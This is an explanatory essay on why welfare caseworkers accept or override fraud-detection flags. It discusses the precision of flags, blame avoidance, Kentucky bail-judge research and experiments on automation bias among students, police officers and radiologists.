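# Why welfare caseworkers defer to fraud-detection systems, and what it costs them to disagree

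## How a fraud flag reaches a caseworker

Welfare agencies pay benefits to people who meet legal conditions, and they check claims to find money paid to people who did not. For a long time they relied on tip-offs, home visits and their staff's suspicions. Many now also use fraud-detection software, which compares records or calculates risks across a whole caseload and flags some claims. A flag signals that a claim may involve fraud or error and that someone should check or stop it. Agencies commonly say that the flag decides nothing, because a caseworker, the official who handles or reviews the claim, makes the final decision. The strength of that assurance depends on whether caseworkers can disagree with a flag in practice, and on how often they do.

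Agencies turn to such software because they know roughly how much money they lose but not which claims they lose it on. According to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), by Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in 2024-25, or 3.3% of its benefit spending. DWP attributed about £6.5 billion of this to fraud, £1.9 billion to mistakes by claimants and £1.0 billion to mistakes by officials. It extrapolated these totals from a sample of claims. For Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, estimated overpayments were £6.35 billion, but DWP recorded only £1.35 billion in new overpayments against particular claimants that year.

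### From records to a flag

A claimant reports their earnings, savings, rent and who lives in the household, and the agency can compare these answers with records held by employers, tax offices or other departments. A data match compares two records by a fixed rule and raises a flag when they differ by more than the rule allows. Suppose a cleaner reports £400 of earnings for March, her employer's payroll return shows £800, and the rule allows a gap of £50. The system flags her claim. She may have hidden some shifts, but she may also have misread the form or received two pay packets in one month because a holiday moved the pay date. The payroll record may even belong to somebody else. When National Audit Office staff visited a DWP service centre, they saw that workers could enter an address in several formats, which made it harder to match the records of a single claimant.

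Matching can also use records that have little to do with money. *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (Zajko, 2023) describes a Dutch system of the mid-2000s that compared a home's water use with the number of people who claimed to live there.

A fraud score, by contrast, is a number produced by a statistical model to rank claims by how likely they are to be fraudulent or wrong. Since May 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used such a model on requests for Universal Credit advances, which tide new claimants over until their first regular payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the tool, describes a classifier trained on the outcomes of past requests that gives each new one a probability of being fraudulent. A high score may rest on a combination of characteristics, none of them suspicious alone, so there may be no discrepancy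 for the claimant to explain. A caseworker who receives a data match can ask why the figures differ, but a score alone gives them only a reason to look at the claim.

Public debate tends to conflate fixed-rule systems with machine learning, and Zajko observes that the label "AI" often covers quite simple automation. A welfare system can fail badly without machine learning. Several of the best-known scandals, including Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system for unemployment insurance, centered on fixed-rule comparisons of income records.

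Someone has to decide how high a claim's score must be before the agency acts. That threshold determines how many claims enter the queue, so an agency with few reviewers has reason to set it high. The tolerance in a matching rule also determines how many claims are flagged. With a tolerance of £500, the rule would not have flagged the cleaner's claim. In DWP's system, a request that scores above the threshold goes to a caseworker, and the National Audit Office notes that payment stops until the caseworker has responded.

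The caseworker then carries out what agencies call human review, a required check of the flag before it affects the claimant's entitlement. For advances, the caseworker looks at the available information and approves or declines the request. The Department for Work and Pensions does not show the reviewer a risk rating or tell them that the model made the referral, and it mixes in control cases so that not every request in the queue is high-risk. This design is unusually careful because it prevents reviewers from relying on a score. They still know, however, that a person or system thought the request needed checking.

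The caseworker may clear a flagged claim, and the payment then goes out. For advances that the model flagged and a person approved, the median delay was one day. The caseworker may instead suspend or refuse payment. If the money has already gone out, the agency can turn the overpayment into a debt, which DWP seeks to recover wherever it has a legal basis, unless recovery would cause financial hardship or would not be cost-effective. Suspected fraud can lead to an investigation and, in the most serious cases, to criminal sanctions. The original flag is no stronger as evidence at these later stages, so only further checking can justify the more serious consequences.

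### What a flag is worth as evidence

Consider an invented agency with 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are wrong. Its system flags 5,000 claims and catches 1,000 of the wrong ones.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 94,000 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The system's precision, meaning the share of flagged claims that turn out to be fraudulent or wrong, is 1,000 out of 5,000, or 20%. Only 2% of claims across the whole caseload are wrong, so staff who checked 5,000 at random would expect to find 100 wrong ones, a tenth as many as they find with the system. A manager with a limited number of reviewers would be foolish to ignore the system. But the other 4,000 flags are false positives, flags on claims that were correct, and anyone who knows only that a claim was flagged should think it four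 times more likely to be correct than wrong.

Both facts are true because correct claims are so common. The system flags half of the wrong claims and only about 4% of the correct ones, so a wrong claim is 12.25 times as likely to be flagged as a correct one. A flag is therefore fairly strong evidence, but the odds that a claim was wrong before the flag were only 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies those odds by 12.25, which gives odds of 1 to 4, or the same 20%.

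A stricter threshold would usually improve precision, but the agency would miss more wrong claims. Suppose it reviewed only the 1,000 highest-scoring claims and 400 of them were wrong. Precision would double to 40%, but the agency would miss 1,600 wrong claims instead of 1,000, and most of the people it flagged would still have correct claims.

A wrong claim is also not necessarily fraudulent. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, gives the usual American definition of welfare fraud as intentional misrepresentation or omission to obtain benefits, and argues that before the pandemic most of what officials called fraud was either honest error or theft by insiders such as agency staff. DWP uses a looser definition in its statistics, counting an overpayment as fraud when it considers that the claimant should reasonably have known they were not entitled to the money. If half of the 1,000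 wrong claims in the example were honest mistakes, only one flag in ten would point to fraud, so a flag that was good enough evidence to open a file would be very poor grounds for an accusation.

Agencies rarely publish the figures needed to fill in such a table for a real system. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the advances tool, reports that the model was 2.9 times as effective at finding fraudulent requests as a comparison sample, but does not give its precision, the share of flags that are correct. If, for illustration, one request in twenty were fraudulent, a model 2.9 times as effective as random selection would have a precision of about 15%. The assessment also shows that the reliability of flags varied with age. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but their flags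 were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) counts a referral as correct when the caseworker refuses the advance, so the reviewer's own decision serves as the test of the model. If staff at the invented agency refused all 1,000 wrong claims and, out of deference, half of the 4,000 correct ones, measured precision would be 60% instead of 20%, although the system had not improved. DWP's control cases offer some protection against this error because reviewers cannot tell them from the model's referrals. Indiscriminate refusals should therefore raise the refusal rate in both groups and lower the reported ratio. The control cases do little, however, for a claimant whom an over-suspicious reviewer turns away.

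A caseworker defers when they accept a flag or score without reading the file, or when their own reading of it would have led to a different conclusion. A worker who examines the evidence and agrees with the flag has not deferred. Letting the system choose whom to check is often reasonable, since somebody has to choose and the flagged cases in the example are ten times as likely to involve fraud as cases picked at random. But a flagged case still has only a 20% chance of involving fraud, so the worker should not treat the flag as proof of guilt.

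Even the milder kind can hurt claimants, because it can pause an advance for a day, and advances are meant for people who cannot wait. The Department for Work and Pensions found that non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be flagged, with no significant difference in how often those flags proved correct. Honest claimants who were non-UK nationals were therefore presumably more likely to have to wait.

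Under the US Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-16*, which remains active, state agencies that suspect an overpayment must independently verify the results of a computer cross-match with a federal database before they suspend, reduce or finally deny benefits. They must also give the claimant a chance to be heard. In later answers to states' questions, the Department applied the verification rule even to wage records that employers had supplied. The state must go back to the employer, or make reasonable attempts to, before it establishes an overpayment. In the cleaner's case, a phone call to the payroll office might have explained the £400 gap.

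### How discretion moved to system designers

All of this assumes that caseworkers have discretion, meaning that they are free in practice to reach a different result on the facts of a case. The standard account of that discretion is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which covers welfare workers, police officers, teachers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens. They are supposed to respond to individuals, but the number of cases pushes them towards mass processing. The Russell Sage Foundation, which publishes the book, lists huge caseloads, ambiguous goals and inadequate resources among their working conditions. Lipsky concluded that the routines these workers invent to cope become, in effect, the policy the public experiences.

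Two decades later, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) argued that in some large agencies this freedom had passed to the people who build the software. Its main case is the Dutch student grant system. Officials there once knew many applicants personally and had great leeway, which they did not always use well. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car could decide he needed no grant.

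Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print letters. But each automated step required standard categories in the step before it, which left officers less room for judgement. By the early 1980s, officers were still formally responsible for every decision, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the case only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call the partly automated stage a screen-level bureaucracy and the stage that follows a system-level bureaucracy, in which officials handle individual cases only when someone complains or objects.

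After this change, the system's designers still exercise discretion, because they must translate the law into code and pick a meaning where it is vague. The designers of the student-grant system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. Designers of a fraud-detection system similarly choose which records to compare, how large a gap to tolerate, where to put the threshold and what to show the caseworker. Each choice affects thousands of cases before any official opens a file. Dedyaev (2026) notes in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that an official could soften a rule for one person, whereas softening a coded rule means redesigning the system.

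The thesis rests on two Dutch case histories, student grants and traffic fines, and Bovens and Zouridis confine it to agencies that process thousands of cases under detailed legal rules. They describe grant officers pressing buttons but do not count how often officers rejected the computer's proposal, so their account gives no rate of deference. They also cite research in which decisions became legally sounder when expert systems fully supported them, and the loss of officials' discretion is hard to regret when they had used it to mark down girls who could sew. Fraud review does not fit the final stage of the thesis, because a person still reviews the flag before the outcome is settled. It looks more like the grant office of the early 1980s, where officials were still responsible for decisions but had lost most of their real choice.

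### Why a worker may let a flag stand

A caseworker who disagrees with a flag can enter an override, a recorded decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Caseworkers might not override a flag because they trust the system, lack the information or time to judge the case themselves, have no authority to decide otherwise, or fear the consequences of overriding it.

Some trust in a flag is sensible, since in the invented agency a flag raises the chance that a claim is wrong from 2% to 20%. Trust becomes a problem when a caseworker gives the machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A biased worker treats the 20% as if it were 90%, and so is more likely to read an ambiguous payslip as a sign that the claim is wrong.

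Other workers do not particularly trust the system but cannot check it. The National Audit Office found that DWP's computer systems do not let staff see everything the department holds on a claimant at once. The number of flags also limits checking. If ten reviewers had to clear the invented agency's 5,000 flags in twenty working days, each would have to close 25 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or one every 18 minutes, which is too little time to ring an employer, write to the claimant and wait for an answer.

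A worker may also see the mistake but have no power to correct it. In the Dutch traffic system that Bovens and Zouridis studied, a public prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. Under the automated procedure, the law no longer allowed this. A benefits officer who can add a note to a file but cannot release the payment is in much the same position.

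Caseworkers who have the knowledge, time and power to override a flag may still let it stand against their own judgement out of fear. They may expect criticism if a claim they cleared later proves fraudulent, or trouble with a manager who wants more savings.

These problems need different remedies. Training might reduce misplaced trust, but it would not help a reviewer who has 18 minutes per file, and more time would not help one who lacks the authority to release a payment. A low override rate is consistent with any of these explanations, and also with staff having read every file and found the flags to be right. Telling the explanations apart requires either cases in which the correct answer is known in advance or testimony from the people who made the decisions.

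## Why accepting a flag can be the safer choice for the worker

A caseworker who accepts a flag out of fear of the consequences may understand the file perfectly well, so her fear is hard to see from outside. Her motive is blame avoidance, or choosing the option least likely to bring her criticism or sanction, whatever its merits. Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2010), argues that blame avoidance pervades government at every level and shapes how organisations are structured as well as the "spin" they put on events. He also argues that blame has some benefits, since it can help establish who is responsible. A caseworker who expects blame for a careless accusation has a good reason to read the file. The effect of blame avoidance therefore depends largely on which mistakes would get her into trouble.

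### Two mistakes and what each costs her

Let p be the caseworker's own estimate, after reading the file, of the probability that a flagged claim is wrong. She can clear the claim, which releases the payment, or pursue it, which here means stopping the payment or demanding money back. If she clears it, she risks blame only if the claim was wrong. If she pursues it, she risks blame only if the claim was correct. Her expected costs are then:

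- Clearing: p × (chance that someone traces a missed fraud to her) × (blame for it) + (effort of justifying the override)
- Pursuing: (1 − p) × (chance that someone traces a wrongful pursuit to her) × (blame for it)

Suppose p, the chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent, is 0.2, which is also the precision of the invented agency's flags. If the caseworker clears the claim, a missed fraud has a 0.5 chance of being traced to her and brings blame of 10 in arbitrary units. Justifying the override adds 0.5, so her expected penalty for clearing is 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 + 0.5, or 1.5. A wrongful pursuit has only a 0.1 chance of being traced to her and brings blame of 5, so her expected penalty for pursuing is 0.8 × 0.1 × 5, or 0.4. She therefore pursues a claim that she thinks is four times as likely to be legitimate as fraudulent. If the chance of tracing a wrongful pursuit rises to 0.5, the penalty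 for pursuing becomes 2.0 and she clears the claim, although she reads the file the same way.

Under the original numbers, the two costs are equal only when p is zero, so she would pursue every flagged claim unless she was certain it was correct. With the higher tracing chance, she would clear any claim she thought less than about 27% likely to be wrong. A manager who saw her accept every flag under the original numbers might think she was lazy or gullible, but a diligent colleague facing the same costs would do the same.

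The effort term looks small, but it strongly affects her decision. Without it, she would clear claims with a p below about 0.09, so she would at least clear the most obvious mistakes. Even if nobody ever traced a missed fraud to her, clearing would still carry a penalty of 0.5 in effort, against 0.4 for pursuing. A tedious form could therefore lead her to pursue a claim even if she had no fear of being blamed.

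Caseworkers do not do these calculations. For the model to apply, they need only a rough sense of which mistakes get people into trouble, which they can pick up by watching what happens to colleagues.

### Where the costs come from

Recording a worker's name and reason each time she overrides a flag makes it easier to trace a missed fraud to her, because an auditor can later search for overrides that lost money. But someone must still discover the fraud, and DWP records only about a fifth of its estimated Universal Credit overpayments. A tracing chance of 0.5 may therefore be too high for many offices. At 0.2, clearing would still be worse for the worker than pursuing, with an expected loss of 0.9, and a worker who had seen one colleague disciplined might overestimate the chance anyway.

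When the appeals process is weak, a caseworker is less likely to face consequences for wrongly pursuing a claimant. If the claimant misses the deadline or cannot face the forms, the error goes unrecorded. Even when an appeal succeeds, a separate team may handle it and never tell the original caseworker the result. Press coverage also affects how much blame a mistake brings. The press will report on one fraudster living well on benefits, but usually not on one family whose payment was stopped by mistake for three weeks, unless someone shows that it happened to thousands.

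Savings targets work differently, because they penalise clearing a claim even when clearing it is right. If a manager counts the money each worker stops or recovers, a worker gets no credit for clearing an honest claimant. A target therefore adds a fixed amount to the cost of clearing, just as effort does. If that amount were 0.7, clearing would cost 2.2, and the worker would go back to pursuing the claim even with the stronger appeals that had made pursuing cost 2.0. *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, an article on the news site The Mandarin, reports a related conclusion by the public administration scholars Moynihan and Nielsen that performance data give officials a stronger incentive to avoid low scores than to do well.

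### What the flag adds

The consequences described so far could also apply to an investigator who works from tip-offs rather than a computer system. A flag affects blame if missing a fraud is worse for the worker when the system had warned her about it.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyses this possibility mathematically. In its model, a person uses private information and an algorithm's recommendation to choose between a safe action and a risky one. The paper's examples are judges and doctors. For a caseworker, stopping the payment is the safe action and paying is the risky one. If c₁ is the harm from stopping a correct claim, c₂ is the harm from paying a wrong one, and p is the probability that the claim is wrong, she does best for the agency by paying whenever p is no higher than c₁ / (c₁ + c₂). If the two mistakes are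 equally harmful, that threshold is 50%.

She may also suffer a personal loss, Δ, but only if she pays against the system's recommendation and the claim turns out to be wrong. This lowers her threshold for stopping a payment to c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ). With c₁ and c₂ both at 1 and Δ at 2, the threshold falls from 50% to 25%. She would then stop payment on a claim she thinks is 30% likely to be wrong, which she would have paid without the added loss.

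A flag therefore changes her estimate of p, which is useful, but it also lowers the estimate at which she is willing to stop a payment, which wastes what she knows. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that she interprets the recommendation correctly, so in their model she follows it too often even though she has no automation bias. They prove that a larger Δ never makes her less likely to follow the recommendation, and that with a very large Δ she departs from it only when she is practically certain. The cleaner's payroll office may have explained the £400 gap over the phone, but the agency doesn't benefit from the explanation if the caseworker is afraid to act on it. If the penalty is high and the worker knows much more than the system, the agency can even do worse with recommendations than without them.

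One reason McLaughlin and Spiess give to expect such a penalty is that bad outcomes attract audits and complaints, and a decision that went against a recommendation is harder to defend. They also note that excessive caution often goes undetected, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In welfare, by contrast, a claimant whose payment stops by mistake knows about it and can complain, so whether the error stays hidden depends largely on how the agency handles complaints.

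The other reason is psychological and applies even when no auditor or manager would blame the worker. In prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose under risk, losses measured from a reference point weigh more heavily than equal gains. If the recommended action is the reference point and losses count twice as much as gains, the threshold in the example falls from 50% to 33%. Evidence that workers follow recommendations too closely therefore does not by itself show that they fear blame.

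McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a flat penalty for every departure from the recommendation, whether or not the departure was a mistake. The effort and savings-target terms above are penalties of this kind. Under a flat penalty, a worker may follow a recommendation even when she is certain it is wrong, which cannot happen when the penalty applies only to her errors.

People can read even a bare number as advice, as a doctor may take a high risk score as a suggestion to order a test. McLaughlin and Spiess extend their model to such cases, so it may also apply to fraud flags, which usually prompt a worker to check a claim rather than refuse it. They propose that designers recommend the safe action less often, or have the system give no recommendation where its predictions are least certain. DWP goes further with its advances model by not showing reviewers the score, so nobody can accuse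 them of ignoring it. McLaughlin and Spiess concede, however, that pressure to follow a recommendation may improve decisions if the worker's priorities differ from the agency's. For example, an official who pays doubtful claims to avoid arguments might make better decisions if an auditor checked them.

### A test on Kentucky bail judges

Agencies usually introduce a prediction and a recommendation together, so comparing decisions before and after cannot show which of them mattered. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found an exception in Kentucky. Judges there decide in a phone call of a few minutes whether an arrested person must post money to leave jail. A court officer could already tell them whether a points checklist rated the defendant a low, moderate or high risk of missing court or being rearrested. In June 2011, a new state law recommended release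 without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright compared low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points for the low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31%, an increase of about half. The risk ratings were already available, so the recommendation should have changed nothing if recommendations matter only because they convey information. The increase is consistent with the idea that they also protect judges who follow them from some of the consequences of a mistake.

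Some of that increase might still come from the information in the risk rating, which some judges had ignored before the law required them to consider it. Albright therefore looked at the boundary between moderate and high risk, where a single point on the checklist determined whether a case received the recommendation. Before the law, judges were 6.5 percentage points more likely to waive money bail just below the boundary than just above it. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 points, and the 6.2-point increase can be attributed to the recommendation.

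Albright made a similar comparison between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation does not. It implied that judges had used the ratings in about 80% of cases before the law. After correcting for the other 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation had an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or 30% to 40% of the 16% base rate at the boundary. Albright's 2024 draft had put the effect at 50% of the base rate. The recommendation also mattered where the rating could have added little to what a judge already knew. For people arrested on minor charges with no risk factors, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

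This is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information. It is weaker evidence about blame, which Albright did not measure. Judges may have followed the recommendation because the legislature had made its wishes clear, or because giving a reason was a nuisance. Albright's direct support for the blame explanation is anecdotal. Judges in New York said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to, and a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Part of the complaint was that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. The Milwaukee case matters here because a fraud flag favours suspicion, while Albright's numbers cover only the Kentucky recommendation, which favoured leniency.

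Kentucky's judges also kept considerable independence. Adding 15 points to 31% gives 46%, so they still required money or refused release in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended otherwise. A brief by the American Constitution Society (2018) on Kentucky and Virginia reports that the reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates and that judges differed enormously in how closely they followed the tools. Its findings are compatible with Albright's, since a judge can waive bail for someone who would have paid it and gone home anyway. But a measurable effect on decisions does not necessarily mean an equally large effect on people's lives.

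*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* comes closer to testing the effect of fear, and the recommendation it studies favours suspicion. Judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Public scrutiny is the most likely cause, since judges presumably do not become more credulous or lose legal powers for a few weeks before an election. But they may have become harsher towards everyone, in which case the recommendation mattered less. Caseworkers also answer to managers rather than voters, and managers' attention does not follow an electoral calendar.

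### Whether deferring protects her

Albright's interpretation assumes that an official faces milder consequences for a mistake if the system recommended it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives reason to doubt this. Elish argues that people may hold a human responsible for what an automated system did, even if that person had little control over it, and draws on several high-profile accidents and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, according to a summary by the ethnographers' organisation EPIC, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

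If Elish is right, a caseworker may be blamed even for deferring. When wrongful debts come to light, the agency can truthfully say that a member of staff approved each one. In the model, this raises the blame for a wrongful pursuit. If it rose from 5 to 20, the expected blame for pursuing would be 0.8 × 0.1 × 20, or 1.6, and the worker in the original example would clear the claim. A worker who expected to be blamed this way would therefore defer less.

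A caseworker who accepts a flag may not expect to be blamed for it later. A manager can complain about a missed fraud within the month, while an inquiry into wrongful debts may take years to begin, and by then she may have changed jobs. Newspapers and the public may also criticise her for following the system, which a manager who chose it can hardly do. So accepting the flag may be safer for her at the time but still leave her exposed later. Elish studied accidents prominent enough to attract the media, so we can't tell from those cases how often this happens or how many operators escape blame.

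### Telling fear from the other explanations

The rival explanations for a flag that nobody overrode differ in what the worker privately thinks and in what would change her decision.

| Explanation | Her private view of the claim | What should lead to more overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of blame | Probably correct | Auditors check refusals as strictly as clearances, or stop tracing overrides to individuals |
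| Automation bias | Probably wrong, because the system flagged it | She studies the evidence before she sees the flag |
| Overload | No settled view | She has more time for each file |
| Lack of authority | Probably correct | The rules allow her to release the payment |

Hiding the flag may not show why reviewers defer to it. If they clear more claims when they cannot see it, they may have been trusting it too much, or they may have been afraid to contradict it. A better test would ask each reviewer for a confidential estimate of p, the probability that the claim is wrong, alongside her official decision. If she puts it at 20% and refuses the claim anyway, misplaced trust is probably not the reason. An experimenter could then vary whether her name appears on the override. If that made no difference, effort or lack of authority would be a more plausible explanation than fear.

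Heavy caseloads and the paperwork required to override a flag are hard to separate as reasons for accepting it. Ten minutes of paperwork matters far more to a worker who must close 25 files that day than to one who must close five. If overrides rise after an agency cuts caseloads, workers may be reading files more carefully, or they may now have time to fill out the override form. Shortening the form without changing the caseload would help distinguish between these explanations.

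More overrides would not necessarily mean better decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose their overrides no better than at random. That result may not apply directly to fraud. At the invented agency, a reviewer who cleared flagged claims at random would be right four times out of five, though she would also let through some of the wrong claims the system had caught.

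### When workers resist

The same reasoning predicts that caseworkers will resist flags when pursuing a claim takes enough extra work. The formulas above include effort only for clearing, but in some offices clearing takes one click, while pursuing a claim requires letters, an interview and a decision that can survive an appeal. If that work added 1.5, the total for pursuing would be 1.9 in the original example, and the caseworker would clear the claim. Staff with more flags than they can investigate might then clear them unread. Claimants would prefer this to unread refusals, but caseworkers would be exercising no more judgement.

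The model also leaves out conscience, since it counts only what may happen to the worker. Suppose stopping an honest family's money would trouble her even if nobody found out, and we count that as a loss of 1.5. Her expected loss from pursuing the claim would then be 0.4 + 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.6, and she would clear it. Officials differ in how much this troubles them, so two of them may treat the same flag differently.

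Colleagues also affect how risky it is for a caseworker to reject a flag. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research on judges and risk tools, reports that judges vary widely in how far they follow recommendations and that organisational influences play an important part in their resistance. In a benefits office, an override attracts little attention if everyone overrides, so the first worker to object takes a bigger risk than those who object later.

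## Experiments on whether officials follow algorithmic advice

Agencies usually cannot tell which of the flags their caseworkers accepted were wrong, which makes deference hard to measure. Experimenters write the cases themselves, so they can plant bad advice and show the same case to other people without any advice. Suppose 60% of reviewers refuse a claim when it carries a flag and 45% refuse it when it does not. The flag then changed the decision for about 15% of reviewers, and the other 45% would have refused anyway. Without the comparison group, a researcher might mistake all of the refusals for deference.

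Much of the experimental evidence comes from students, pilots, police officers, radiologists and members of the public. Their tasks differ from fraud review in ways that affect how far the results apply to welfare caseworkers.

### Following a prompt against the instruments

Psychologists first studied automation bias mainly in aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work done before the age of machine learning, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed a response. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

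The aid failed to report six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed every one.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it, because the aid was right about everything else. They underestimated its accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Yet they followed its wrong instructions about two times in three. A survey that asks caseworkers whether they trust their fraud-detection system could therefore miss this kind of reliance.

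A caseworker who accepts a false positive makes much the same mistake as a student who obeyed a wrong prompt, but a student who obeyed every prompt would have been right 94% of the time, while a caseworker at the invented agency who refused every flagged claim would be wrong four times out of five. She might learn to distrust such a system, since psychologists have found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human adviser after seeing each make similar mistakes. But she won't see the system's mistakes if she refuses claims without reading the files.

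The experiment also cannot fully separate the effect of trust in the aid from that of workload, because the joystick task never stopped and checking a gauge took attention away from it. Students with the aid found the session no easier than those without it, so the aid did not clearly free them to check its prompts.

### Advice that fits what an officer already thinks

Unlike the students, experienced officials have their own knowledge to weigh against a machine's advice. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested 124 Dutch police officers in an online survey in 2021. The officers read up to three short written scenarios, about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, they had to choose between two locations for intercepting the fleeing suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one. The Dutch police were developing a similar system at the time.

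The researchers had interviewed other officers to learn which location most police would favour. After a cash-machine robbery, this was the one near the highway, because such robbers nearly always flee in fast cars. The system recommended either the expected location or the other one at random, and gave a short reason only in some cases.

Officers rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7. Advice that matched the usual police view averaged about 5.25. Advice that went against it averaged 4.73 without a reason and 4.98 with one. After adjusting for repeated answers from the same officer, Selten and colleagues estimate a gap of 0.38 points between matching and conflicting advice, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.62. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds that the officer chose the recommended location.

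The paper concludes that police officers do not blindly trust AI but follow advice that confirms what they already thought. Its data support only a weaker claim, because even unexpected advice scored above the midpoint of the trust scale, and the main tests did not compare how often officers followed expected and unexpected advice. If matching officers' expectations affected their choices only through trust, the 0.38-point gap in trust would raise the chance of following the advice from 50% to about 52%. The real effect may well be larger, because officers can follow expected advice just by choosing the place they would have chosen anyway. Measuring this requires a group that received no recommendation. The researchers had one but left it out of the analysis because it did not fit their preregistered hypotheses.

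The result also calls for caution because, among officers who received no explanation, those who got the expected advice reported more trust in technology generally. The difference was under 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, and Selten and colleagues suspect that the advice itself may have caused it. But a difference of that size could account for part of the 0.38-point effect. The experiment is decent evidence that officers prefer advice they agree with, but much weaker evidence of how many would act against their own judgement on a system's advice.

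### Selective adherence

Weighing advice against existing beliefs can be useful when an official's beliefs come from experience, but it is harmful when they are prejudices. Selten and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which algorithmic advice did not override decision-makers' existing stereotypes. Dutch participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that a human expert had made it. They followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, so the experiment found no automation bias. This is a narrow test, because the result would be the same if participants had given both kinds of advice too much weight.

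A follow-up experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference. One experiment about teachers is weak evidence of what happens in a benefits office, but the pattern would be hard to detect there if it occurred.

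Suppose the invented agency flags 1,000 claims from a minority and 1,000 from the majority, and 200 in each group are wrong. Reviewers refuse all the wrong claims, along with 30% of the correct claims from the minority and 10% of those from the majority.

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong claims, all refused | 200 | 200 |
| Correct claims refused | 240 | 80 |
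| Flags overridden | 560 | 720 |
| Apparent precision if every refusal counts as correct | 44% | 28% |

Honest claimants from the minority would be three times as likely to lose their money as honest claimants from the majority. An auditor might still conclude that reviewers were thinking for themselves, because they had overridden 64% of all flags. If the agency measured the system's accuracy by how often reviewers refused flagged claims, flags on the minority would look far more reliable than flags on the majority, although both were equally accurate. A model trained on those decisions might then flag even more claims from the minority.

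### Why radiologists deferred more

Radiologists in another experiment were much less able to resist bad advice. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, those with little or moderate experience detected cancer with about 80% accuracy, but this fell to about 22% when an AI system gave them a wrong result. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from nearly 80% to 45%.

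The radiology and police experiments had different results partly because the researchers measured different things. The radiologists' task had a correct answer, so researchers could measure the harm from bad advice directly as errors. The police experiment mainly measured how much officers trusted a recommendation, and a person can distrust advice and still follow it, as Skitka's students did.

The difference in tasks probably matters too. A police officer who reads about a cash-machine robbery may think of waiting on the highway before she looks at the recommendation, while a doctor looking at an ambiguous medical image may have no firm opinion to weigh against the machine's. Differences in the stakes are a less convincing explanation, since missing a cancer is at least as serious as waiting on the wrong road. Experiments with risk scores in criminal justice have also found no clear evidence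 that people defer by default, so the radiologists' result is not necessarily typical of all professionals.

If people defer more when their own opinion is weaker, caseworkers are likely to defer most to flags they cannot easily check. They would then defer more to a fraud score than to a data match, because a bare score leaves them in much the same position as a radiologist with an unclear image. No experiment described here tested this, but researchers could easily do so by giving caseworkers the same claims with either a data match or a score.

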